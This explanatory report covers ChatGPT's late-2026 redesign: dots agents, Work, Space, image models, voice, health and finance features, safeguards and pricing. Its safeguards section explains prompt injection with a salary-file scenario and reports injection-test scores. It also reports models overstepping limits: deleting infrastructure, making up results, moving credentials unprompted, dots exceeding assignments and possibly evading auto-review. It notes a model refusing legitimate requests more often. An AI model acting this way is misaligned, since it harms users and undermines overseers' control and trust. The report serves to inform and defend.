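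Using a dot did not count toward a subscriber's allowance for the first month, and OpenAI said it would set terms for each plan after that. But according to ClawBeat's summary, the Work and Codex chats a dot started did count. On 29 October, as the free month ended, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on two of its three Pro plans. If a dot's work now counts toward the allowance, the increase would let subscribers on those two plans use a dot more before reaching their limit.

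According to Dent's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), OpenAI was testing dots on the $20 Plus plan by 20 November. A full release on Plus would matter more than any feature added in the autumn, because so far the people best placed to judge dots have been those who already pay the most for ChatGPT.

### One job, done two ways

OpenAI's July announcement suggested using scheduled tasks to monitor customer feedback and to update a presentation as comments arrive. OpenAI had already offered businesses something similar in the spring, called workspace agents. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes one that monitored Slack, support channels and public forums and turned feedback into prioritized tickets.

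Suppose a product manager at a kettle company presents the week's complaints every Friday at 10:00. Customers write to a Gmail address, and shop staff post comments in Slack. She asks Work to read the past seven days of messages, group the complaints by theme and update the chart in her slides. After correcting a few categories, she tells it to repeat the job every Friday at 8:00.

A task created in a ChatGPT project cannot open slides stored in that project, so she keeps them in Google Drive. The task may need her approval to change a file there. If she is on a train at 8:00 and misses the notification, the task pauses, and she presents last week's chart at 10:00. Scheduling the task for Thursday afternoon would be safer.

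Suppose that on Tuesday 15 customers report that their kettles did not switch off. The scheduled task will count those emails correctly, but not until the end of the week. An event-triggered task would read them on Tuesday, but if its instructions cover only the chart, it will only add 15 to a column.

With a dot, she could set a broader goal, such as keeping the slides current and warning her about anything urgent. The dot might notice the pattern on Tuesday, search Slack to see whether the engineers know, start a Work task to compare serial numbers, and text her. If she replies that the fault affects only kettles made in March, the dot can use that on Friday's slide, whereas she would have to add that fact to the scheduled task herself.

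The dot also has to judge what is urgent. It might text her about every sticky lid, or treat 15 emails about a dangerous fault as routine. She can check the scheduled task by counting the messages, but a warning that the dot should have sent and didn't is much harder to notice. If she only needs an accurate chart each week, the scheduled task is the better choice, and it doesn't require a Pro subscription.

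### Space, Pages and Slides

Her colleagues may want to change the presentation too. They can do that in Space, ChatGPT's shared area for files and documents. Shipper compared it to Google Drive, except that people can work there with their dots. Space is available to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users on the web and in the desktop app, and replaces the file Library for accounts that have it.

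People can start a Page in Space from a conversation, a template or a blank document, then write on it themselves or ask ChatGPT to revise the text, add a chart or build something interactive. Each collaborator uses their own ChatGPT, and sharing a Page does not expose anyone's private chats or memory. But everyone who can open the Page sees what ChatGPT adds to it. If the product manager asks for background on the kettle fault and ChatGPT includes a line from a confidential email, her colleagues can read that line.

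OpenAI added a presentation editor, Slides, to Space in October. Collaborators can also leave comments in it, present directly from ChatGPT and supply an older deck as a style reference. This would suit the Friday meeting better than sending files back and forth. A Meetings plugin, in beta on Macs for Pro and Business users, can take notes at the meeting and save a summary with action items in Space.

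Projects remain separate from Space, which is a little awkward because both are places to gather material for a piece of work. By mid-November, *ChatGPT*, OpenAI's index of help articles, had added guides to teams and to recurring tasks that coworkers manage together. A weekly report can therefore belong to a group instead of depending on one employee's account.

### How much of the personal agent exists

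People can already reach a dot in most of the ways Sottiaux described in June. He also mentioned talking to it in the car, but OpenAI presents ChatGPT's support for Apple's CarPlay as a way to hold voice conversations while driving, not as a way to reach a dot.

Dots are more advanced at work tasks than at personal ones. Newton's dot dealt with a lawyer, a bookkeeper and an insurance broker. For personal tasks, a dot can shop and book hotels through Wallet, but only for some American subscribers. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet* predicted an assistant that would book a restaurant and later remind the user which dishes contain allergens. A dot has the memory and connections to attempt this, but missing an allergen is much more serious than sending a clumsy email, and the early tests offer little evidence about such errands.

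Sottiaux also spoke as if everyone would have such an agent. Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Meta already offers its own agent, Muse, for free and plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions.

OpenAI may also let each person use more than one agent. Bonifacic reported that users would soon be able to control several dots. According to *Introducing dots*, OpenAI offers organizations specialist dots and is also bringing these to Microsoft's Agent 365. An employee might have a personal dot for the family calendar and use another that belongs to her employer. That would be less convenient than the single agent Sottiaux described, but many people would probably prefer to keep their work and personal agents separate.

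## Image generation and other additions to Chat

Many people open ChatGPT for a birthday card, a translation or an explanation of a blood test, and have no work to delegate to an agent. OpenAI kept adding to Chat throughout the overhaul, although one of its senior employees had called chat dead in June. Chat gained better image models, replies that contain working calculators, a voice mode that users can interrupt, and connections to medical and bank records. However, on 9 July, the day Work launched, OpenAI stopped letting people start new group chats.

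### Making and editing images

The Financial Times had expected the redesign to steer people toward image generation. Users ask for a picture in an ordinary chat, attach a photo if they want ChatGPT to work from one, and describe any changes in later messages. Image generation is also available in Work and Codex. OpenAI has upgraded the image model twice since the spring.

Images 2.0, released in April, was OpenAI's first image model that could reason before drawing. It could search the web, check its own output and generate up to eight images from one prompt, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). Someone making a poster for a museum trip could ask it to look up the opening hours first. OpenAI gave every user the model but limited its thinking mode to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to heise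 online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*.

Within 12 hours of its release, Images 2.0 led every category of Image Arena, a public leaderboard of image models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported a 242-point lead over Google's Nano Banana 2, the largest the leaderboard had recorded. If the scores work like chess ratings, as they usually do on such leaderboards, people would prefer OpenAI's image to Google's about four times out of five.

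The next version, Images 2.5, came out on 8 September and mainly improved editing. If a user wants to change the start time on a flyer for a winter fair from 2 pm to 3 pm, the difficulty is changing one digit without also changing the faces, the lettering or the colour of the tent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says the new model is better at leaving the rest of a picture alone, and that quality holds up over a series of edits. The head of product at Higgsfield AI, one of the first customers, praised "how well it understands what not to change". OpenAI chose that testimonial and illustrated the improvement with videos, not an error rate, so a user still has reason to check the whole flyer before printing it.

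On a phone, users can open an image full-screen and comment on the part they want changed, or type "@Sketch" and draw a rough layout for ChatGPT to turn into a finished picture. Templates for posters, product photos and other common formats help people who don't know what to ask for. Users can include the prompt when they share an image, so a friend can make a version with their own photo. At launch, the templates worked in Chat but not in Work.

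Images 2.6 followed on 4 November and added short animated GIFs. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says the new version generates images 50% faster than before. The September version had already cut waiting times by up to half. An image that took a minute in April might take 30 seconds in September and 15 or 20 in November, depending on whether "50% faster" means half the time or 1.5 times the speed. The savings add up because people rarely accept the first attempt. By November, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, up from 3 billion in September.

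OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard label stored in the file, to help others identify images made with its tools. Free users can also make images, but OpenAI kept their image limit when it lifted the limit on text chats in August.

### Intelligent UI

On 7 October OpenAI released GPT-6 in Chat with a feature called Intelligent UI (user interface). The model selects the format of each answer, which can be text, a diagram, a side-by-side comparison, or something the user can operate, such as a calculator, a bill splitter or a game. OpenAI had already added interactive quizzes in August and flashcards in September, but each served one purpose and the user had to ask for it.

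Suppose someone asks how long it will take to pay off a $3,000 credit card debt at 24% annual interest by paying $150 a month. The plain-text answer is short. It will take 26 months and cost about $870 in interest, if the card charges 2% a month and they make no new purchases with it.

With a calculator in the reply, she can change the numbers herself. She raises the payment to $250 and sees she would finish in 14 months and pay about $465 in interest. A diagram could show the two balances falling side by side. People are more likely to try five different payments when each one takes a second than when they have to ask again for the same figures.

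A mistake in a calculator affects every result, and neat controls may make the user less likely to doubt what she sees. She can test this one with a case where she knows the answer. A $3,000 debt at 2% a month gathers $60 in interest in the first month, so monthly payments of $60 should never reduce it. If the calculator still gives a payoff date, its formula is wrong.

OpenAI says the model can still use plain text when that works best. A calculator or diagram wouldn't help someone who asks which year a treaty was signed, for example. GPT-6 can also begin to answer while it is thinking or using tools, and add further findings to the same reply. This shortens the wait, but someone who reads only the first paragraph may miss a later correction.

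The release reached every plan, as Moon reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026). Subscribers on Plus and above got GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users got the smaller GPT-6 Luna a day later. The Pro setting, meant for the hardest questions, ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in Chat. It did not support Intelligent UI at launch, so its answers could not include the calculators.

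### Voice

OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode on 8 July, the day before it launched Work. The new model, GPT-Live-1, can listen and speak at the same time, so users can interrupt it while it is talking. Voice conversations take place inside an ordinary chat, where the spoken answers also appear as text. GPT-Live-1 can search the web, use ChatGPT's memory and look at images, but at launch it did not support video or screen sharing.

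Free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, which Go subscribers also use. OpenAI at first excluded company and university workspaces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* records that Business customers got voice on 23 July, with one hour included and each further minute charged at five credits. In September OpenAI set new daily limits of three hours for Go and Plus and 15 hours for the $100 Pro plan, with no limit on the $200 plan.

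Voice has to reply instantly, which leaves little time for reasoning. Since 9 September, it has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or more reasoning. In October, a revised model, GPT-Live-1.1, used more varied short phrases to tell users it was searching and had more natural accents in several languages.

Voice gradually became a way to carry out tasks as well as to talk. It gained file uploads and access to projects in August, and plugins in late September. Users can now ask what is in their calendar and which email a meeting is about. From the same date, subscribers could also ask Work aloud for a document or spreadsheet, on the web and on phones. If they hang up before Work has finished, the task can continue in text.

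### Health and personal finance

Two other additions, Health and Finances, let ChatGPT answer questions from a person's own records. Health can show a person's latest and previous cholesterol results and their medications in one place. ChatGPT can use these to explain the latest result, so the person doesn't have to type in the number or remember the previous one. Finances does much the same for spending, savings and investments. In the credit card example, the user could let ChatGPT look up what she owes and how much she usually has left at the end of the month.

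| Feature | What the user can connect | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Supported medical records and Apple Health | Adults in the United States on Free, Go, Plus and Pro, since July |
| Finances | Bank and other financial accounts, through the service Plaid | Pro and Plus in the United States by June, Free and Go since October |
| Credit score in Finances | A credit report and score from Experian | Plus and Pro in the United States, since September |

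Health is available on the web and iPhone, and Finances is available on both of those and Android. The Health page shows lab results, sleep and activity, and since late September users have been able to select a single chart or record and ask for an explanation. The credit score in Finances updates monthly. Users connect it separately from their bank accounts, so they can follow their score without giving ChatGPT access to those accounts.

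OpenAI says it does not use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. It also says Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but people will probably use it for something close to diagnosis, because anyone who asks what an abnormal result means wants to know whether they are ill. The feature's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how often the model gets medical facts wrong.

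### Which model answers in Chat

OpenAI tunes separate versions of its models for conversation and replaced the main one in Chat three times between August and November.

| Release began in 2026 | Plus and Pro | Free and Go |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated for Chat | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| 23 November | GPT-6.2 Sol, tuned for Chat | No change |

The August models, Sol and Luna, gave fewer answers with factual errors than the older GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's internal test on medical, legal and financial prompts. Such answers were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). These reductions are relative, so a 68% cut could mean a drop from 20 faulty answers in 100 to about six, or from five in 100 to fewer than two.

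Free and Go users also got unlimited text chats, subject to checks for abuse, and a "Think" button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* stressed that free users got more chats but a weaker model. This is probably a good trade for everyday questions, since Luna did nearly as well as Sol on the error test and users who run out of messages get no answer.

Plus and Pro users got a slider with five settings for how much the model thinks before it replies. The Decoder doubted that it would help, because most people had ignored the earlier menu for switching models. Whether people used the slider mattered more from September, when OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching these subscribers to slower reasoning, except for safety purposes. Someone who leaves the slider on the fastest setting now gets a quick answer even to a hard question. Intelligent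 UI arrived three weeks later and let the model choose the form of an answer, but users still had to choose how much thought went into it. Leaving that choice to users was odd for a company that, according to the Financial Times, was betting on models that work out what people want.

About a week after GPT-6.2 Sol arrived in Work, OpenAI released a version for everyday conversation in the Chat tab to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users (Europa Press, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas*, 2026). Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026) summarises the system card, OpenAI's own report on the model's tests. According to the card, the new version follows instructions more reliably, notices smaller details in pictures and takes better account of a user's preferences when it searches the web. On questions where users had earlier reported a factual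 error, it makes things up much less often than GPT-6 Sol.

The new model's error rate is about the same as its predecessor's on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. The upgrade is therefore unlikely to give more accurate answers to people who have connected their health or bank records. OpenAI acknowledged that these tests cannot measure how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use. The new model refuses legitimate requests slightly more often, and it follows OpenAI's default behaviour more closely even when users are allowed to change it.

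OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 at the same time as the upgrade to GPT-6.2, which some users did not want. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of the older model considered GPT-6.2 inferior.

### Several agents inside one chat

On 16 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro, the version of the model that eligible Pro subscribers can select in Chat. It became faster and better at using plugins to carry out tasks. It can also divide a request among several agents working in parallel. The user follows their progress in the conversation and can open each finished part to see what the agent did.

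Suppose a homeowner asks whether to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump. One agent could compare models, another could look up subsidies where she lives, and a third could estimate running costs from local energy prices. GPT-6 Pro would then combine their findings in its reply. If the result looks too good, she can open the third agent's work and check which electricity price it used.

In September, this would have been a job for Work, which already had sub-agents. GPT-6 Pro now does it in Chat, the part of ChatGPT meant for quick questions. The thinking slider had also come to Chat from Work, and Voice, which began in Chat, now starts tasks in Work. Pro subscribers can no longer choose between Chat and Work just by deciding whether they have a question or a task.

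She still needs Work if the agent has to open a folder on her computer, run for hours on its own computer, or build a website that other people can use. But Chat can search for a restaurant table and Work cannot, so the features aren't divided by a simple rule.

The distinction is clearer for people who pay less. OpenAI has announced parallel agents in Chat only for Pro, and free users still use Chat mainly to ask questions, though the answers may now include a calculator. Brockman plans to merge Chat and Work by the end of the year, which would remove the choice of tab for everyone but would not by itself give free users the agents that Pro subscribers already have in Chat.

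## Permissions, oversight and privacy when an agent acts for the user

Once people connect their mail, files and browser to ChatGPT, it can act on some of its mistakes. If Chat puts the wrong name in a draft email, the user can fix it before sending, but an agent with access to the mailbox may send the email to the wrong person, and the user can't count on being able to recall it.

Those connections also bring in text written by strangers. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email or web page in the same prompt, so it can mistake text in either of those sources for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override its rules. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in something the agent reads while working for a user, who may never see it. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT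 dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its defences against hidden instructions "do not eliminate" the risk.

### Sending a file outside the company

Suppose a payroll manager asks Work to email October's salary file to an outside auditor. Her request is legitimate, but sending the file to the wrong address would reveal what everyone at the company earns. That could happen if the model picks the wrong contact or follows an instruction in another document in the folder to send the file elsewhere.

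She first has to connect Google Drive and Gmail. Drive's permissions still apply, so the agent can only open folders that her account can access. Since late August, users on most paid plans have been able to connect more than one Gmail account. If she connects her personal Gmail too, the agent could send the file to the auditor from that address by mistake. The simplest way to prevent this is to leave her personal account unconnected.

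The next safeguard is a setting that controls when ChatGPT must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes four levels, which would apply to the salary file roughly as follows.

| Setting | Reading the file in Drive | Emailing it to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks first |
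| Allow low-risk actions | Probably does not ask | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Does not ask |

OpenAI doesn't offer "Allow all actions" as a workspace-wide default, though it can be available for individual apps. No permission level overrides a company's restrictions or OpenAI's own safety protections.

ChatGPT's default personal setting is "Allow low-risk actions". In September OpenAI extended this default to new Health connections, so ChatGPT can use health data when it seems relevant without asking each time. OpenAI said more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow this. The company still considers it a sensitive action to email a running partner a training plan based on that data, and emailing a salary file should surely count as one too.

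An approval request is useful only if it shows what the agent is about to do. By default, the Apple Messages plugin, which OpenAI added in August, asks the user to approve the message and the recipients. The payroll manager needs the same information, plus the name of the attachment. If ChatGPT also asked her about every file it opened, she might get used to approving requests without reading them, including the important one.

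ChatGPT asks the user before it completes a reservation or payment in the cloud browser. For the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, OpenAI requires the user to take over. Dots can also look for ways to help without a request, but this background work is read-only, according to Techkoll's *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026). For example, a dot can notice that an auditor is waiting for a file, but it has to start an ordinary task before it can send anything.

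### The automatic reviewer

OpenAI introduced another check, called auto-review, with Work in July. One of OpenAI's most advanced models examines important actions in connected services before they happen. OpenAI says this helps prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information.

For the salary file, the reviewer would have to judge whether the email matches what the manager asked for. An address that appears only in a document the agent has just read should be treated as a warning sign. But the reviewer is also a language model, so misleading text might lead it to the wrong decision too. It can't account for the auditor changing firms last week unless that is written somewhere it can access.

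Dots go through a separate check before they act, and owners can set Custom Rules for them, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). With GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch, OpenAI added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. If it detects one, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation and let the user decide what to do.

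### What administrators can restrict and inspect

The payroll manager's company may have decided in advance whether Work can email the file. An administrator can decide who may use an app and, for many apps, which actions it may perform. If the company let Work read Gmail but not send from it, Work could find the auditor's address and prepare the message, and the manager would send the file herself.

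Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them. On the Business plan, apps are on by default, so smaller companies start with more open settings even though they are less likely to have security staff.

Permissions from ordinary roles add up, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. A manager whose payroll role lacks Gmail access can still use Gmail if another of her roles allows it. Lockdown Mode, a separate control, can block a capability even when a role grants it.

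Drive has a similar problem. A company can let ChatGPT search a stored index of its files as well as open them live, and restricting live access may not restrict what ChatGPT finds in the index. An administrator who wants to keep salary files away from the agent has to check both types of access.

After an agent sends an email, eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can look it up through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. The records can include the request to an app and information about the response, but coverage varies by app, and OpenAI tells companies to check it before relying on the logs. A good log would show which file was sent and where, but it would not recover the file.

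The Ledger, a newsletter, highlighted a change in OpenAI's privacy text under which workspace administrators can "view, access, export, and delete" users' conversations. OpenAI's help page says that Business administrators do not automatically gain access to members' ordinary private chats. Both can be true if the privacy text describes the organisation's rights and the help page describes the tools on a particular plan. An employee who wants to keep a conversation from an employer is still safer having it outside a work account.

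### How well the safeguards work in tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the models available when Work launched. The security company NeuralTrust reported two of the card's prompt-injection scores for Sol, the strongest of those models. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026) lists the same two scores, plus three for asking the user's permission during computer use, though Tabbit could not recheck them against the original. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) is the source of the figures for the later GPT-6 Sol.

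| What OpenAI tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting injections through connected apps | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% |
| Resisting injections through search and function calls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% |
| Asking before financial actions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% |
| Asking before high-risk actions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% |
| Asking before other actions that need confirmation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% |
| Resisting direct injections | GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% |
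| Resisting indirect injections | GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% |

OpenAI added more prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6 in August. Like the earlier results, they show few failures in direct chat and more when attacks arrive through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

If the scores are simple success rates, GPT-6 Sol failed about one indirect test in 35 but only one direct test in 10,000. Most emails contain no hidden instructions, so an ordinary user's risk per email is far lower than one in 35. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and at the same failure rate, 35 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of fooling the model at least once.

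Other safeguards matter because prompt injections can succeed. Suppose an injection works against GPT-5.6 Sol nine times in 100, and the model fails to ask before a high-risk action one time in 100. If the failures were unrelated, both would happen together only nine times in 10,000. But an instruction that causes a model to send a file may also stop it from asking first, so the combined rate could be higher. A permission setting enforced by the surrounding software is safer than relying on the model to ask.

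The GPT-6 Sol results also apply more directly to Chat than to Work. OpenAI published them on 7 October, when it released the model in Chat, and said the models behind Work and Codex were not changing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of some of the same technology by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. These evaluations cover the model's alignment (whether it does what people intend) and how easily others can monitor it. OpenAI reports prompt injection separately, so the scores in the table come from the company's own tests.

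NeuralTrust argues that OpenAI now bases its case for safety on the controls around the model, which run on OpenAI's servers, and that developers who build their own agents must recreate them. NeuralTrust sells AI security, so it has an interest in saying this, but the 91% score supports it. OpenAI similarly describes its protection as layers of testing, monitoring and access controls. Work users get those layers without having to build them.

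EchoLeak, a flaw in another product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can happen when the layers fail. Cross reports that it could have let data leave an organisation without the user doing anything. Being careful about what to click does not protect a user against that, and approval requests help only if the software shows them.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Even without an outside attack, an agent can do things its user has not authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It deleted computing infrastructure, made up results and moved login credentials without permission. NeuralTrust considers this behaviour the most important security finding in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI attributed the increase to the model's greater persistence.

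Persistence also makes Work useful. If Gmail rejects the salary file because it is too large, a persistent agent will look for another way to deliver it. Compressing the file would be fine, but uploading it to a public file-sharing site would not, even though the auditor would receive it either way. The manager should therefore specify the permitted method as well as the result.

A persistent agent might also try to bypass auto-review. OpenAI now tests for this, and both the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) have sections on whether models comply with the reviewer's decisions.

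Techkoll reports that OpenAI's own tests flagged 19.7% of dot runs because the dot went beyond its assignment. Each run gave the dot many tasks one after another, so the rate per task would be lower. If each run had 20 tasks with the same independent risk, for example, the rate would be about 1.1% per task. A flag doesn't mean that the dot caused harm. The figure for the whole run is still more relevant to a dot's owner, because dots are meant to take on one task after another.

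On 2 December OpenAI gave dots an Activity view, where owners can see current and past tasks and check the steps in each. Owners can also pause a dot. Xcelcor recommends checking the view once a week, which is reasonable for research tasks but not often enough for tasks that involve sending messages.

### Saved logins and open sessions

The same day, OpenAI began letting dots sign in to supported websites with saved logins once the owner approves. The login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a phone's password manager or the outside service 1Password. OpenAI says the model never receives the password when the login comes from 1Password. That protection does not cover a password the owner pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

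As in Work, the session can stay open for later tasks after one approved login. Notebookcheck, a technology site, objects that the session now sits on a cloud machine the user cannot see. Websites recognise a signed-in browser by a cookie, a small file that can be enough to get into the account without the password or a second security code.

OpenAI keeps this browser separate from the user's own, so the agent can't see the user's tabs, history or saved passwords. Users can clear the cookies for one site or all of them, which signs the agent out. By default the browser asks before opening each new site, and OpenAI advises against the setting that always allows it. These controls address much of Notebookcheck's concern, but only for people who remember to use them. Someone who gives a dot access to an online shop for one purchase has little reason to leave it signed in for the next month.

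### What OpenAI stores and may use for training

An agent's work leaves more data behind than a conversation does. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent took screenshots of the websites it used, and they stayed in the user's history until the user deleted the chat. OpenAI disclosed at the time that a limited number of its staff and service providers could access them.

That agent also launched with memory turned off, which AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists among its safety measures. Dots have memory because they have to pursue a goal over weeks, and they share their memories with the rest of ChatGPT. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not erase what the dot already has. Owners cannot view or delete a dot's memories one by one, so if a dot learned one employee's salary from the payroll file, its owner could not remove just that fact.

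OpenAI removes deleted workspace conversations from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. According to The Ledger, the only exception used to be a legal requirement to keep the data. OpenAI has since added cases where keeping it longer is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. Deleting a conversation does not delete related data held by other companies, such as an email in Gmail or a salary file in an auditor's inbox, which remains subject to those companies' rules.

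By default, OpenAI does not train its models on Business, Enterprise or Edu content, including information from connected apps. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI can train on chats, a dot's actions and data from connected apps. Since October, users have been able to lock a chat behind a PIN. This hides the chat from the ordinary history but does not change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company may train on it.

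Techkoll raises the problem that if someone connects a mailbox, the dot can read messages from friends, doctors and colleagues who never chose to share them with it. OpenAI answers privacy concerns mainly by pointing to the account holder's choices. It also promises in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* never to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. These promises limit what happens to a friend's email, but the friend has no setting to stop the dot from reading it.

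### Why Europe waited for dots

OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the launch of dots on 29 September. It gave no reason in its release notes, and it did not say when those subscribers would get access. Business Premium customers had access everywhere (Le Recul, *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous*, 2026).

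European privacy law may be the reason, since a dot reads personal messages and remembers what it learns. That would fit the exception for businesses, because an employer takes on legal duties for the personal data its staff handle, while a consumer deals with OpenAI alone. But OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it may have needed more time to prepare a consumer launch. The same countries also had to wait for other features, including Sites and Computer History, which is off by default.

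On 2 December, after a 64-day wait, OpenAI extended dots to Pro subscribers in all three places and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide, ending the limited Plus test that had begun in November. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) reported the British launch for both plans. OpenAI was releasing dots to Plus subscribers gradually, so they might have to wait a few more days. ChatGPT Wallet purchases remained limited to the United States, according to Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026), so a dot in Berlin could search for a hotel but not pay for it with Wallet.

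## How the redesign is meant to raise revenue

Dots also give Plus subscribers a new way to use up their allowance, the amount of agent work included in a subscription. A subscriber who runs out can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits, which are prepaid units of agent work. OpenAI earns more when subscribers upgrade or buy credits, and the redesign leads more people to face that choice.

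### From a free chat to a paid agent

Most people use ChatGPT without paying. Early in 2026, about one in 18 weekly users had a consumer subscription. In June, before the redesign, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed limits on free users' messages, uploads, images and Codex use. Since August, free users have been able to ask unlimited text questions, but OpenAI still limits their agent work, so they are more likely to reach a limit when they delegate a job.

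Suppose a bakery owner uses the free plan to write social media posts. ChatGPT suggests connecting her email, and she installs the desktop app and asks Work to compare a year of flour invoices. This saves her an afternoon, so she asks for the same analysis of butter, eggs and packaging, but her allowance runs out halfway through. She can wait for it to renew or pay $20 a month for Plus. A limited group of Free and Go users can buy credits instead, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*.

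Plus subscribers have two usage limits, one for a five-hour window that begins with their first message and one for a week. If they reach either limit, they have to wait, upgrade or pay for more. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* says eligible subscribers can also buy an instant reset, which refreshes both limits as soon as the payment goes through.

Credits expire after 12 months. Users can also turn on automatic reload, which buys more credits when their balance falls below a minimum. In OpenAI's example, a user with 40 credits, a minimum of 100 and a target of 500 would buy 460 credits. At four cents each, those would cost $18.40, nearly the price of another month of Plus. A monthly cap on these purchases is worth setting before turning the feature on.

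The ChatGPT add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint draw on the same allowance as Work, so drafting a price list in Word leaves a user less for Work. Since August, OpenAI has shown eligible paying users suggestions on the home page that take account of their past conversations and connected tools. These suggestions can lead subscribers to use agents more and perhaps to need a higher plan.

All this depends on the first few tasks going well. A task uses up the user's allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or fails to finish. If the flour comparison had failed, the bakery owner would have used much of her free allowance and seen no reason to pay for more.

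### Why an agent task costs more than a reply

A simple chat reply may need only one request to the model, while an agent makes many and resends the growing history of the task with each one. Even with caching, this takes much more computing.

OpenAI's rate card for business customers prices agent work by the token, so it gives an idea of the difference. In late November, GPT-6.2 Sol cost 50 credits per million tokens of new input, 2.5 per million of cached input and 250 per million of output. *Codex pricing*, by the software vendor Morph, gives the price of a credit as four cents. The table applies these rates to a short reply and to a 50-step task in which each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history.

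| | Short reply | Agent task with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 tokens (0.1 credits) | 50,000 tokens (2.5 credits) |
| Cached input | None | 1,225,000 tokens (3.1 credits) |
| Output | 500 tokens (0.1 credits) | 10,000 tokens (2.5 credits) |
| Total | 0.2 credits, about 1 cent | 8.1 credits, about 32 cents |

The agent task costs about 36 times as much as the reply. OpenAI says a typical Codex task with this model takes 2 to 15 credits, so the example is realistic. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the same number of tokens would cost about $1.29. These figures are prices, not OpenAI's own costs, but the amount of computing differs for the same reason.

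Companies that pay by credit do not always see this difference on their bills. OpenAI charges them a flat 10 credits for a Chat message that uses GPT-6 Sol to reason, however long the reasoning takes, and nothing for a message on the fastest setting. A hard question in Chat can therefore cost a company 40 cents, while a small coding task costs eight cents.

### Plans and prices in December 2026

Morph and Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing*, a guide from another software vendor, list the same prices.

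| Plan | Price per month | Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited, without Codex Cloud |
| Go | $8 | Limited, without Codex Cloud |
| Plus | $20 | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Larger allowance, currently no five-hour limit |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance of the Pro plans, plus Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra |
| Business Standard | $20 per user with annual billing | About the same five-hour limits as Plus, then shared credits |
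| Enterprise | Negotiated | Depends on the contract |

The Business plan requires at least two users, so a freelancer cannot buy it. It also has a more expensive Premium seat with a larger allowance.

The Pro plans are mainly for people who use agents heavily. When OpenAI introduced the $100 plan, it included five times as much Codex use as Plus, and the $200 plan included 20 times as much, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Launches $100/Month ChatGPT Pro Plan for Heavy Codex Users*. A subscriber who moved from Plus to the $200 plan therefore paid half as much per unit of Codex use, provided they used their full allowance.

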